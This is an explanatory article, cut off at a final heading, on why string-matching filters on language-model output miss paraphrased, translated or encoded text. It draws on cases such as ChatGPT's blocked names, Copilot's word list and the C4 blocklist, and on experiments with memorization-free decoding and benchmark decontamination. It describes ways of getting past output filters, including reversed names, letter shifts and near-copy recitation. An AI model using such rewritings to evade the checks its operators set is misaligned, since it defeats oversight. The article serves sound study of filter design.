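# Why word and pattern filters fail when language-model output is paraphrased, translated or encoded

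## Filters that check strings, and rules that concern meaning

A syntactic filter accepts or rejects a text by its characters alone. The swear filter on an internet forum, for example, compares each new post with a list of words and blocks or blanks out any matches. A developer can apply the same kind of test to the output of a language model (a program that generates text, such as a chatbot) before people read it. But the rules behind such filters usually concern what a text says, and people can say the same thing in other words, in another language or in a code, so a filter that stops one wording may miss another.

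### Strings and filters

A string is a finite sequence of characters from an alphabet Σ, and Σ* is the set of all such strings. A language model builds strings from tokens, which are short runs of characters. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining what models write, defines a language model as a function from the tokens so far to a probability for each possible next token, and requires a vocabulary large enough to spell every string in Σ*. This definition doesn't limit a model to correctly spelled English.

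Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a filter in equally general terms. The company that provides the model chooses a set P of permitted strings, and the filter is a function f on strings:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is itself a permitted string, for instance "I am unable to answer". The definition covers every filter that looks at one text at a time, including one that employs a second language model as judge. A filter is syntactic when it settles whether x is in P by looking for patterns in the characters.

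Suppose that Dana's colleagues are planning a surprise party, and that the office chatbot, which Dana also uses, has access to the calendar. The colleagues want to keep the chatbot from telling Dana, and the sentence they have in mind is "The party is on Friday." They could try three filters:

- A word list with the single entry "party". It blocks any text that contains the word, in capitals or lower case.
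- A regular expression, which is a compact notation for a pattern of characters. The pattern `part+y.*friday`, with capitals ignored, matches any text in which "party", spelled with one or more t's, comes somewhere before "Friday".
- An exact-match check, which compares the whole output with the stored sentence and blocks it only if every character agrees.

The table shows what each of them does with the sentence, with five rewritings of it, and with a sentence about a contract.

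| Text | Word list | Regular expression | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party is on Friday. | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| The celebration is on Friday. (synonym) | passes | passes | passes |
| The partty is on Friday. (misspelling) | passes | blocks | passes |
| La fête a lieu vendredi. (French) | passes | passes | passes |
| Die Party ist am Freitag. (German) | blocks | passes | passes |
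| Uif qbsuz jt po Gsjebz. (each letter moved one place along the alphabet) | passes | passes | passes |
| The other party signed on Friday. (a contract) | blocks | blocks | passes |

Some of these catches are luck. The word list stops the German sentence only because German has borrowed the English word, and the regular expression stops the doubled t only because its author thought of it. Together, all three filters would still miss the synonym, the French and the shifted letters.

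Let F be the set of texts that the colleagues' rule forbids, and B the set that a filter blocks. A missed text is in F but not in B, and a false alarm is in B but not in F. In the table, the exact-match check misses five of the six forbidden texts and raises no false alarm. The word list and the regular expression each miss four and block the innocent sentence about the contract.

Computer security has older terms for these two demands, soundness and transparency. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that watch a running program and can halt it, suppress some of its actions or insert new ones. Soundness requires that everything an outsider can observe obeys the rule, and transparency requires that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed it. A missed text is a failure of soundness, and a false alarm is a failure of transparency. Soundness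 alone is easy to achieve because, as Ligatti and colleagues observed, a monitor that always produces one fixed, harmless sequence of actions enforces any rule, though often not usefully. For example, a chatbot that answered every question with "I am unable to answer" would keep the party secret.

### Rewriting and closure

A rewriting is any change from one string to another. It is meaning-preserving if the intended reader can recover the same content. An encoding is a rewriting by a fixed rule that a reader can undo exactly. Examples are the letter shift in the table and base64, a standard way of writing computer data in 64 printable characters.

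Both definitions depend on the languages, keys and knowledge of the receiver, meaning the person or program that reads the output. The French sentence reveals the party if Dana reads French or has a translation app. The shifted letters reveal it only if Dana knows the shift or works it out. Glukhov and colleagues likewise treat an encoded version of a forbidden text as being as forbidden as the original, provided that the recipient can reverse the encoding. They apply this condition to software too, since a program cannot run a scrambled script until something unscrambles it.

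A filter for a rule about content has to cope with all of these rewritings, and the mathematical word for what it needs is closure. A set is closed under an operation if the operation never leads out of the set. The natural numbers are closed under addition, for example, but not under subtraction, because 1 − 2 is not a natural number. For texts the operation is rewriting. Write x → y for "x can be rewritten as y". A forbidden set F is closed under rewriting if

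x ∈ F and x → y together imply y ∈ F.

If x → y and y → z, a closed set that contains x must contain y, and therefore z, even if nobody would accept z as a direct rewriting of x. The choice of which rewritings to count therefore matters a great deal. If a summary counts as a rewriting of the text it summarises, then "The party is on Friday" leads to "Something is happening on Friday". A closed set of forbidden sentences that contains the first must also contain the second, which is general enough to be true of most Fridays.

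The relation is simpler to work with when it is an equivalence, meaning that every text is a rewriting of itself, every rewriting can be reversed, and a rewriting of a rewriting is also a rewriting. An equivalence sorts all strings into classes, with each string in exactly one class. A closed set F must then be a union of whole classes, because if F contains one member of a class, every other member is a rewriting of it and must be in F too. Ligatti and colleagues make this a condition on rules in their theory. If two sequences of program actions are equivalent, a rule must allow both or forbid both. For example, closing a file twice is, in some systems, the same as closing it once. Opening a network connection and then sending data can be the same as one instruction that does both, and the order in which a program opens two unrelated files may not matter. An engineer who knows the system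 can supply equivalences like these. For sentences in a natural language, it is much less clear what the relation should be, or whether ordinary sameness of meaning is an equivalence at all.

Six strings are enough to see how closure works. Assume that Dana reads French and that the six are the only texts the chatbot can produce:

1. The party is on Friday.
2. The celebration is on Friday.
3. La fête a lieu vendredi.
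4. The fire drill is on Friday.
5. The fire drill takes place on Friday.
6. Lunch is at noon.

The classes are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Six strings have 64 subsets, but only eight are closed, because a closed subset contains all or none of each class. The colleagues' rule forbids {1, 2, 3}. A word list containing only "party" blocks {1}. Adding "celebration" extends this to {1, 2}, which still misses the French sentence. A list containing only "Friday" blocks {1, 2, 4, 5}, which also misses the French sentence and suppresses both notices of the fire drill. Adding "vendredi" gives {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which is closed and includes everything the rule forbids, but still blocks both notices, so Dana never hears about the fire drill. A filter must block a closed set to match the rule exactly, but not every closed set matches the rule.

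More generally, a rule about meaning treats all members of a class alike, so a filter that blocks some members and passes others must make at least one error. If the rule forbids the class, the texts that the filter passes are missed texts; if the rule allows it, the texts that the filter blocks are false alarms. A filter's designer can choose which kind of error to risk, but can avoid both only if the filter never splits a class.

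### Rules about strings and rules about meaning

These problems do not arise when a rule is about characters, such as "never print the password heron-41". The rule forbids exactly those texts that contain that eight-character string, so a program can test for it directly, with no misses or false alarms. A rewritten text that no longer contains the string does not break the rule.

Changing the verb to "reveal" makes the rule broader. "Never reveal the password" also forbids spelling it backwards, or describing it as a wading bird, a hyphen and the number after forty. This is a semantic specification, meaning a rule about what a text conveys or enables, whatever its wording. "Never reveal how to do this" is of the same type, and only rules of this type need closure. People often write a rule about strings when they want one about meaning, because a program can check the rule about strings.

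Glukhov and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a ban on instructions for harmful activities, which is semantic, and a ban on ethnic slurs, which they class as syntactic. The slur ban fits its category imperfectly, because a reader recognises a slur with one letter changed, and most people who want the word blocked would want the variant blocked too. A better example, from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), is the remark "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky even though it is hard to attribute the snark to any particular word. According to the paper, software can compile a constraint on characters or words into a structure that efficiently represents all the texts satisfying it, whereas a constraint on tone or attitude usually takes the form of a neural network, which cannot be compiled this way.

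Checking a text for a pattern is quick and gives a definite answer, but Glukhov and colleagues accept that a text can pass every such check and still break the rule the checks were meant to enforce.

Some institutions write rules that explicitly cover rewritten versions of restricted information. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified information, defines "information" to include any knowledge that a person can communicate, regardless of its physical form. Under the order, anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", must mark the new document consistently with the source. This is close to a legal statement that the set of classified information is closed under rewriting. The rule can work because the person paraphrasing has the source and can see its markings, whereas an output filter has only the finished text.

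### Who does the rewriting

Users often ask language models to translate or paraphrase text, usually for innocent reasons. For *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models represent grammar and meaning, researchers asked ChatGPT4 to paraphrase sentences loosely, using a different sentence structure. They kept only the pairs whose word overlap was below 0.65, which left roughly 2,000. An exact-match list of the original sentences would have stopped none of those paraphrases.

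Other rewritings come from someone who knows about a block and wants to get past it, such as a forum user respelling a banned word. Most people think of this case first, and it makes the problem look like a contest that a diligent enough list-keeper might win.

The model can also rewrite text without intending to evade anything. It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and chatbots commonly pick at random among the likelier ones, so the same question can produce "The party is on Friday" one time and "They're celebrating on Friday" the next. Dana can learn about the party this way even if neither Dana nor the chatbot intends it. Motive affects how often rewritings appear and how strange they are, but closure doesn't depend on motive, so a gap in a set is the same for all three kinds of author.

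### Where a specification must be mathematical

A rule for human readers can leave "the same content" vague, but a proof needs an exact definition. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term guaranteed-safe AI for a family of approaches that aim for a quantitative guarantee, such as a formal proof or a bound on the probability of harm, where most current practice relies on testing. These approaches have three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, the verifier can check only rules that relate inputs to outputs, which for a chatbot are both strings. "Dana does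 not learn of the party before Friday" is a rule about an outcome, and proving it would take a model of Dana, including which languages Dana reads. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more serious case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and concede that this rule is hard to formalise because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but warns that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Recent work has made more progress on rules that do not depend on meaning. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a guarantee for the software layer through which an AI agent acts on other systems, covering every action the agent can request through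 that layer, regardless of the model behind it. Their rules apply to actions of fixed types, such as a file operation or a payment, and do not use the meaning of the agent's words, so the guarantee does not cover truthfulness or other properties of content.

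## The record of word lists in use

Companies used word filters on email, web searches and user names for years before applying them to language models. Most of the evidence from those years is anecdotal, but it includes both filters that blocked acceptable text and filters that missed text they should have blocked.

Spam is a familiar example of text that word lists miss. When email providers blocked the names of popular drugs, spammers misspelled them, for example by replacing an i with a 1, and customers could still read the advertisements. A provider can add misspellings to its list, but if people can recognise each letter in five forms, a six-letter word has 5⁶ = 15,625 readable spellings.

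The most famous false alarm dates from April 1996, when AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Engineers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. In February 2003, a new spam filter at the House of Commons blocked emails in Welsh and emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Parliament was debating. A year later, Hotmail rejected the surname of a Scot called Craig Cockburn and first advised him to spell it with a zero, which would have passed the filter even though readers would still recognise the word.

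Widening a filter to catch respellings can cause new false alarms. In 2008 the filter on the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, compared the sounds of words as well as their letters. It blocked searches for the town's name because "wh" in Māori usually sounds like an English f, which makes the start of the name sound like an obscenity. Filters were still causing false alarms in October 2026, when the games publisher Chaosium announced a new name for the fictional god Shub-Niggurath, mainly because automatic filters kept flagging the old one as a racial slur.

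Chinese has many words that sound alike, and internet users in China have long substituted one for another to get around censorship. For instance, they write "river crab" (*héxiè*) instead of "harmonious" (*héxié*), an official word that became slang for censorship. Blocking a character can also block unrelated searches. After rumours in July 2011 that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, censors blocked searches for his surname. The same character means "river", so people could not search for the Yangtze either.

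On TikTok and other social media, people write "unalive" for "kill" or "commit suicide" because they believe the platform hides posts containing the usual words. They often can't tell whether it does, so some of this vocabulary may be a response to filters that don't exist. A platform could add "unalive" to its list, but it would also block posts that use the word to discuss preventing suicide.

### Copilot's list of 1,170 words

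GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a coded list of 1,170 words and would neither respond to input nor produce output containing any of them. Many of the words were offensive, but the list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to *Banned*, NYU's account of the research. A programmer typing a list of countries could therefore trigger the block.

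GitHub stored the list as hashes, which are short codes computed from the words. Users could not read the list because nobody can simply run the computation backwards. Changing one letter of a word gives an unrelated hash, so a hashed list misses near matches unless the software standardizes the spelling first.

Dolan-Gavitt called Copilot's filter "really just a list of bad words" and thought that some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. If so, the intended rule was something like "don't say anything embarrassing about politics", which is about meaning rather than specific words. Blocking the word "Israel" is a poor way to enforce that rule because Copilot could still write an embarrassing comment about the Middle East without naming a country.

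Programmers later complained in a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, that the assistant went quiet when their code dealt with gender. One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary fields in a database. Some suspected a list of banned words, though the cause is unconfirmed. (Copilot's filter for suggestions that copy existing code is separate.)

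### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It replied that it was unable to produce a response and then ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user received it. Another news report, kept by the AI Incident Database, describes ChatGPT abandoning an answer partway through and deleting the text it had already shown, which is consistent with a filter that reads the output as the model writes it. The block did not affect developers who used OpenAI's models through the API, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product and the models could write the name.

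Users tried asking for the name indirectly. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat ended even when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A correct answer would have to contain the name, although the request did not. The filter worked well as a way of enforcing "never print the string David Mayer" because it checked the output, so the wording of the question made no difference.

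OpenAI probably blocked names to stop false claims about the people who had them. Ars Technica traced the practice to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. If it did so by blocking his name, the filter also stopped every true sentence that named him, and it could not stop a false one that described him without naming him.

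Users also found blocks on the names Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. OpenAI did not explain the individual entries, but a spokesman said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Many users guessed that "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Ars Technica found no evidence for this, and IFLScience noted that "David de Rothschild" did not trigger the block. If the guess had been right, the filter would have missed its target under a name he commonly uses while blocking mentions of everyone else called David Mayer. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or thousands of people share the name, and gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting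 a class list that includes a David Mayer.

OpenAI then said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. By Tuesday 3 December ChatGPT could write the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other names still produced the error.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

Outsiders could see some of the words that Copilot and ChatGPT blocked, but not how much innocent text the filters stopped. Researchers can measure this in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages that Google researchers assembled to train language models. They took a snapshot of the web from April 2019, applied several filters, and removed every page that contained any word on a public blocklist, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues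 (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist and compared the two versions.

The blocklist reduces the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. This must be partly because a single listed word is enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. If listed words occurred at random, at an average rate of one in 10,000, a page of 430 words would have a 4% chance of removal and a page of 1,400 words a 13% chance.

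Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The list was also meant to remove hateful and obscene language, so not all of the remaining 69% were false alarms, but its users did not intend it to remove medical and legal pages.

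Next they searched for 22 kinds of reference to identity, such as gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. The sample was small, and most of the pages in it were offensive or sexual.

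The largest differences were between dialects. Software trained on 60 million tweets assigned each page to its most likely variety of English, and the blocklist removed the following shares:

| Variety assigned by the software | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The blocklist contains no grammar, so it can only have matched these pages by their vocabulary. It also takes no account of who is speaking, although Dodge and colleagues note that people find one reclaimed slur on the list less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

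In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same dialect software. They found 447,032 documents in African American Language (their term) before the blocklist was applied and 280,604 afterward, a loss of 37%. These documents fell from 0.11% to 0.07% of the corpus.

They also gave reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents and found features of African American Language in fewer than half at every level of the software's confidence, and in only 23% where its confidence was 90% or above. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% and the 37% therefore apply to pages that the software classified as African American English, and the rate for pages that really are in the dialect could be higher or lower. A second measurement still suggests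 that the effect is real. Deas and colleagues used a different program to look for 17 grammatical constructions typical of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them became rarer after filtering with the blocklist.

The same study also examined texts that the blocklist missed, which few studies do. The three readers judged 28.9% of the African American Language texts that survived the blocklist to be inappropriate for a language model to generate. They agreed with one another only slightly, so the percentage means little. But many of these texts contained listed words in altered form, such as "fuk", or a swear word with most of its letters replaced by asterisks. The people who wrote them cannot have been trying to get past C4's blocklist, since the pages were already online when the corpus builders applied it. The list failed on ordinary spelling habits, since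 some writers like to spell that way and others use asterisks out of politeness.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training sets from the web, but developers have continued to use them, including to remove hazardous scientific material. Replacing a blocklist with a trained model does not automatically help speakers of African American Language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, most of them based on models that score a text's language, toxicity or quality, and found that 13 were more likely to discard text in African American Language than text in the English associated with white Americans.

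### Keyword lists in Chinese standards

China's standards for generative AI explicitly mention keyword lists. The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets a minimum of 10,000 entries for a provider's keyword library, including at least 200 for each of eight political and public-order risks, such as inciting separatism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These category minimums total only 2,500, so a provider can choose how to distribute most of the entries. The provider should update the library at least once a week.

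These numbers are not strictly a legal requirement. They are in Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference" in its heading and marked with the usual term for a non-binding appendix on the contents page of the Chinese original, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The main text requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. Where a model runs on the user's own device, providers must check its output with technologies such as keyword libraries and update the libraries regularly. Neither provision sets a minimum size for the keyword list. The whole document is also a recommended standard, as the T in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates. But it is partly meant to support the process by which providers register their services with the authorities, so providers have good reason to follow it.

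An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, states that the library "should" have 10,000 entries. It defines provisions with "should" as recommendations that do not affect the overall result of an assessment. The requirement may be stricter for training data, since a draft companion standard on that subject, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts its keyword library in a normative appendix, which is binding.

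TC260's 2024 document also limited false alarms. A provider had to test its model on at least 300 questions it should answer, about subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of them. A service that blocked every mention of ethnicity would fail this test. The 2025 appendix still calls for a bank of at least 500 such questions.

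### Word filters on sale in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, still offer word filters for AI systems in 2026. Amazon's filters are part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of controls that customers can apply to a language model. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can list up to 10,000 words or phrases of at most three words each, and the service looks for exact matches in both prompts and responses. Amazon also maintains a list of profanities that customers can switch on.

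Microsoft's guide to blocklists for Azure AI Content Safety sets the same limit of 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists. A library of the minimum size in the Chinese recommendation would reach the limit at either company, and the 15,625 spellings of a single six-letter word would exceed it. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, customers of that service can choose between an exact match and a regular expression, which can cover many spellings in one entry.

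Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* explains how an administrator can ban phrases in Gemini Enterprise, Google's chatbot for businesses. The administrator has to choose between two kinds of match, each of which makes a different error. If the banned phrase is "Hello", a simple match rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld", while a word-boundary match rejects only the first. If the obscenity contained in "Scunthorpe" were banned, a simple match would block the town's name, as AOL did thirty years ago. A word-boundary match would allow the name, but it would also allow any banned word that someone had run together with its neighbour.

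None of the three companies presents word lists as the main defence. Microsoft tells customers that its trained classifiers are enough for most moderation, and that blocklists are for terms specific to each customer's use. Amazon suggests listing profanity and the names of competitors and products. Lists used more broadly can easily flag harmless text. Microsoft's sample entries, "bleed" and "blood", would flag a question about donating blood.

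### What cases from the field can show

Nearly all of these cases became known because someone noticed a false alarm. A person whose name or town a filter rejects sees an error message, and may complain or tell a reporter. A missed text produces no error message, the filter does not record it as forbidden, and the person who receives it may be happy to have it.

An operator can estimate how many texts a filter misses only by reading a sample of what it passed, and the sample must be large when misses are rare. Suppose a chatbot's filter passes ten million answers a day and one in 10,000 of them breaks the rule, so the filter misses 1,000 a day. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen passed answers has about a 90% chance of finding no violations (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The reviewer would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

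The known false alarms are not a representative sample either. Journalists favour amusing cases, such as a town with a rude name. Users found the blocked names in ChatGPT by trying ones that interested them and sharing the results online, so an entry for an obscure private person could have gone unnoticed. Dolan-Gavitt's research on Copilot gave the size of the whole list, but not how often each word interrupted someone's work. Correctly blocked obscene messages don't make the news. In C4, texts that Deas and colleagues' readers judged inappropriate or stereotyped were more common in the version without the blocklist, which is some evidence that the list removed part of what it was meant to remove.

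The field record is good evidence that both errors happen, including when nobody is trying to evade a filter. It gives hardly any information about how often filters miss texts, and it can't show whether a particular filter did more good than harm.

### The case for keeping them

Word filters need very little computing power and no second model because they only compare strings. This may be why the Chinese standard mentions keyword libraries specifically for AI that runs on a phone or laptop. Word filters are also quick to change. Microsoft says a new blocklist entry usually takes effect within five minutes, whereas retraining a classifier takes much longer.

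It is also easier to find out why a word filter blocked something. Microsoft's service reports which entry matched and where in the text, so a customer can delete an entry that causes a false alarm. Dodge and colleagues could measure the damage in C4 because the blocklist was public and anyone could run the process without it. A company loses much of this advantage if it hides the list, as GitHub did with its hashes, or doesn't explain the entries, as with OpenAI's names.

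Word lists work best for fixed identifiers, such as an account number or the code name of an unreleased product, where the rule is about the string itself, as it was for the password heron-41. They work less well for people's names, because many people can share a name and one person can go by several.

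## Experiments on exact-match filters

Experimenters measure what a filter misses by choosing the forbidden content in advance, such as training passages or test questions, and counting how much of it gets through. The best-documented experiments concern filters that look for copied runs of text. Developers use these filters to stop a model from reciting its training data and to keep test questions out of that data.

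### A decoder that cannot recite

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. In 2022 GitHub Copilot let programmers block suggestions that matched public code. According to GitHub's documentation at the time, the filter compared each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and withheld the suggestion if it found a match or near match of about 150 characters.

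GitHub did not publish the details, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter of their own. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training set, the Pile, is public. Their method, memorization-free decoding, works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. They set n to 10. To produce each new token, the software goes through four steps:

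1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The software joins a candidate token to the nine tokens before it, which makes a 10-gram.
3. It looks up that 10-gram in a stored set of 10-grams from the training data. If the 10-gram is there, it sets the candidate's probability to zero.
4. It picks a token from those that remain. In the experiments it always took the most likely one.

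If the stored set contains every 10-gram in the training data, the output can never include ten consecutive tokens of it.

The Pile holds 825 gigabytes of text, which is too much to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues therefore used a Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly as a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a 10-gram, the software computes seven different hashes of it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the same hashes and checks the same positions. If any of the bits is 0, the 10-gram is not in the set, so the filter never misses a 10-gram it stores. If all seven are 1, the 10-gram is probably in the set, but other entries may together have set those bits, so the filter produces some false positives.

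For N entries and a false-alarm rate p, the row needs

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)²

bits. At the rate of 1% that the researchers used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per entry, however long the entry is. They stored only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models mostly memorise repeated text. The result took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion entries. Storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Lookups cost very little: a single processor core did 10,000 of them in about 50 milliseconds.

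The filter blocked almost all exact copying of the test passages. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 of them word for word without the filter and four with it. Those four were not in the stored set because each occurs fewer than ten times in the Pile.

### Near-copies

The people an exact-match filter protects usually want it to block near-copies too. If a model recited someone's medical record, changing a comma would hardly help. To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in the generated text that also occur in the original. They treated anything above 0.75 as a copy. Every example they read above that threshold was clearly memorised, though they warn that a human judge might not agree in all cases. Even with no filter running, they found up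 to twice as many memorised passages with this measure as with exact matching.

A text can pass the filter and still score as a copy. Suppose a model is reciting a 50-word passage, each word is one token, and the filter forces a different word at every tenth position. No ten consecutive words match the original, but 45 of the 50 single words still do, as do 40 of the 49 pairs, 35 of the 48 triples and 30 of the 47 runs of four. The BLEU score is about 0.76.

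The filter usually changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens the model generated. It reduced copying, and the average score stayed near 0.6 for models of every size, although larger models would have copied more without the filter. Passages a model had not memorised hardly changed. However, some outputs were still close copies, many of them lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

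The changes were often misspellings, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" for "and". Producing them doesn't require any intention, though Ippolito and colleagues write that models "cheat" the filter. When the filter blocks the most likely token, the next most likely is often another way of writing the same thing, and the model can then continue the memorised passage.

Copilot produced near-copies too, with its own filter switched on. When the researchers gave it unaltered passages that occur many times in the Pile, without asking for altered text, it continued some of them almost word for word, with a misspelling, a few changed capitals or different spacing. Copilot also reproduced memorised code when the researchers changed the style of the prompt, because it carried the new style into the code it was copying.

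The 10-gram filter also had false alarms. Ippolito and colleagues checked how many reference answers from several standard tests the filter would have interfered with. It would have interfered with 88.6% of the summaries of US legislation, and one of the blocked phrases was part of the title of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. Some of these matches must be coincidences in the Bloom filter, since a long summary contains many 10-grams and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The highest rate was 99.6%, for a set of short Russian texts. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is built around English and splits a Russian word into many tokens, so ten tokens may be only a few common words. A larger n would reduce the false alarms but let longer copies through.

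These models are small by current standards, and GitHub may have changed its filter since. But the arithmetic of the 50-word passage does not depend on the model, and a more capable model has more ways to say the same thing. Some developers now try to prevent recitation during training rather than filter it from the output. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open models trained with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of what the model learns to predict. This suppressed verbatim recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times, but it may not have suppressed paraphrased recall.

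### Test questions in other words

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Developers therefore search their training data for the questions and remove any they find, a process called decontamination. They usually search for n-grams that the data and the questions share. Because researchers also have the questions, they can check for any the search missed if the developer publishes the training data.

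Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that are equivalent in content to a test question but very different as text. One test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contains a function that does the same job, but its description uses different words and its code uses a different method.

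To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts. Texts with similar content tend to have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree, with a maximum of 1. The researchers embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, including all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data (the general text that a model learns from first). For each programming question and each of five datasets, they took the most similar 0.1% of training items, picked 100 of these, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each was a duplicate. They then used a stronger Gemini model to check the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, Gemini 3 Flash identified at least 96% of the equivalent ones and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the others.

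Every question in MBPP, a set of elementary Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. So did 76% of a set of harder problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The researchers then ran several published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
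| GPT-4: any shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These numbers need some care because they count much more than paraphrases. A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, so it can be a more general problem or one that supplies the key idea. The table therefore doesn't show how well these methods, which developers designed to find copies, would do on plain rewording. MBPP's exercises are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain solutions by programmers who never saw the benchmark. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, so some of the easy copies were probably gone before the researchers started counting.

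Duplicates that exact-match filters miss do affect test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on artificial duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half, and reworded duplicates helped as much as exact copies. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates made almost no difference. In a more realistic test, with duplicates making up only 4 in 10,000 training items (the researchers' estimate of the natural rate), accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 or 11 points. The effect was smaller on some other benchmarks. Decontamination that filters only copied strings therefore only partly stops training data from inflating scores.

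An exact-match check would have found some of the contamination. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in one of Olmo 3's training datasets word for word. The developers have since corrected the error.

### Rewording and changed numbers

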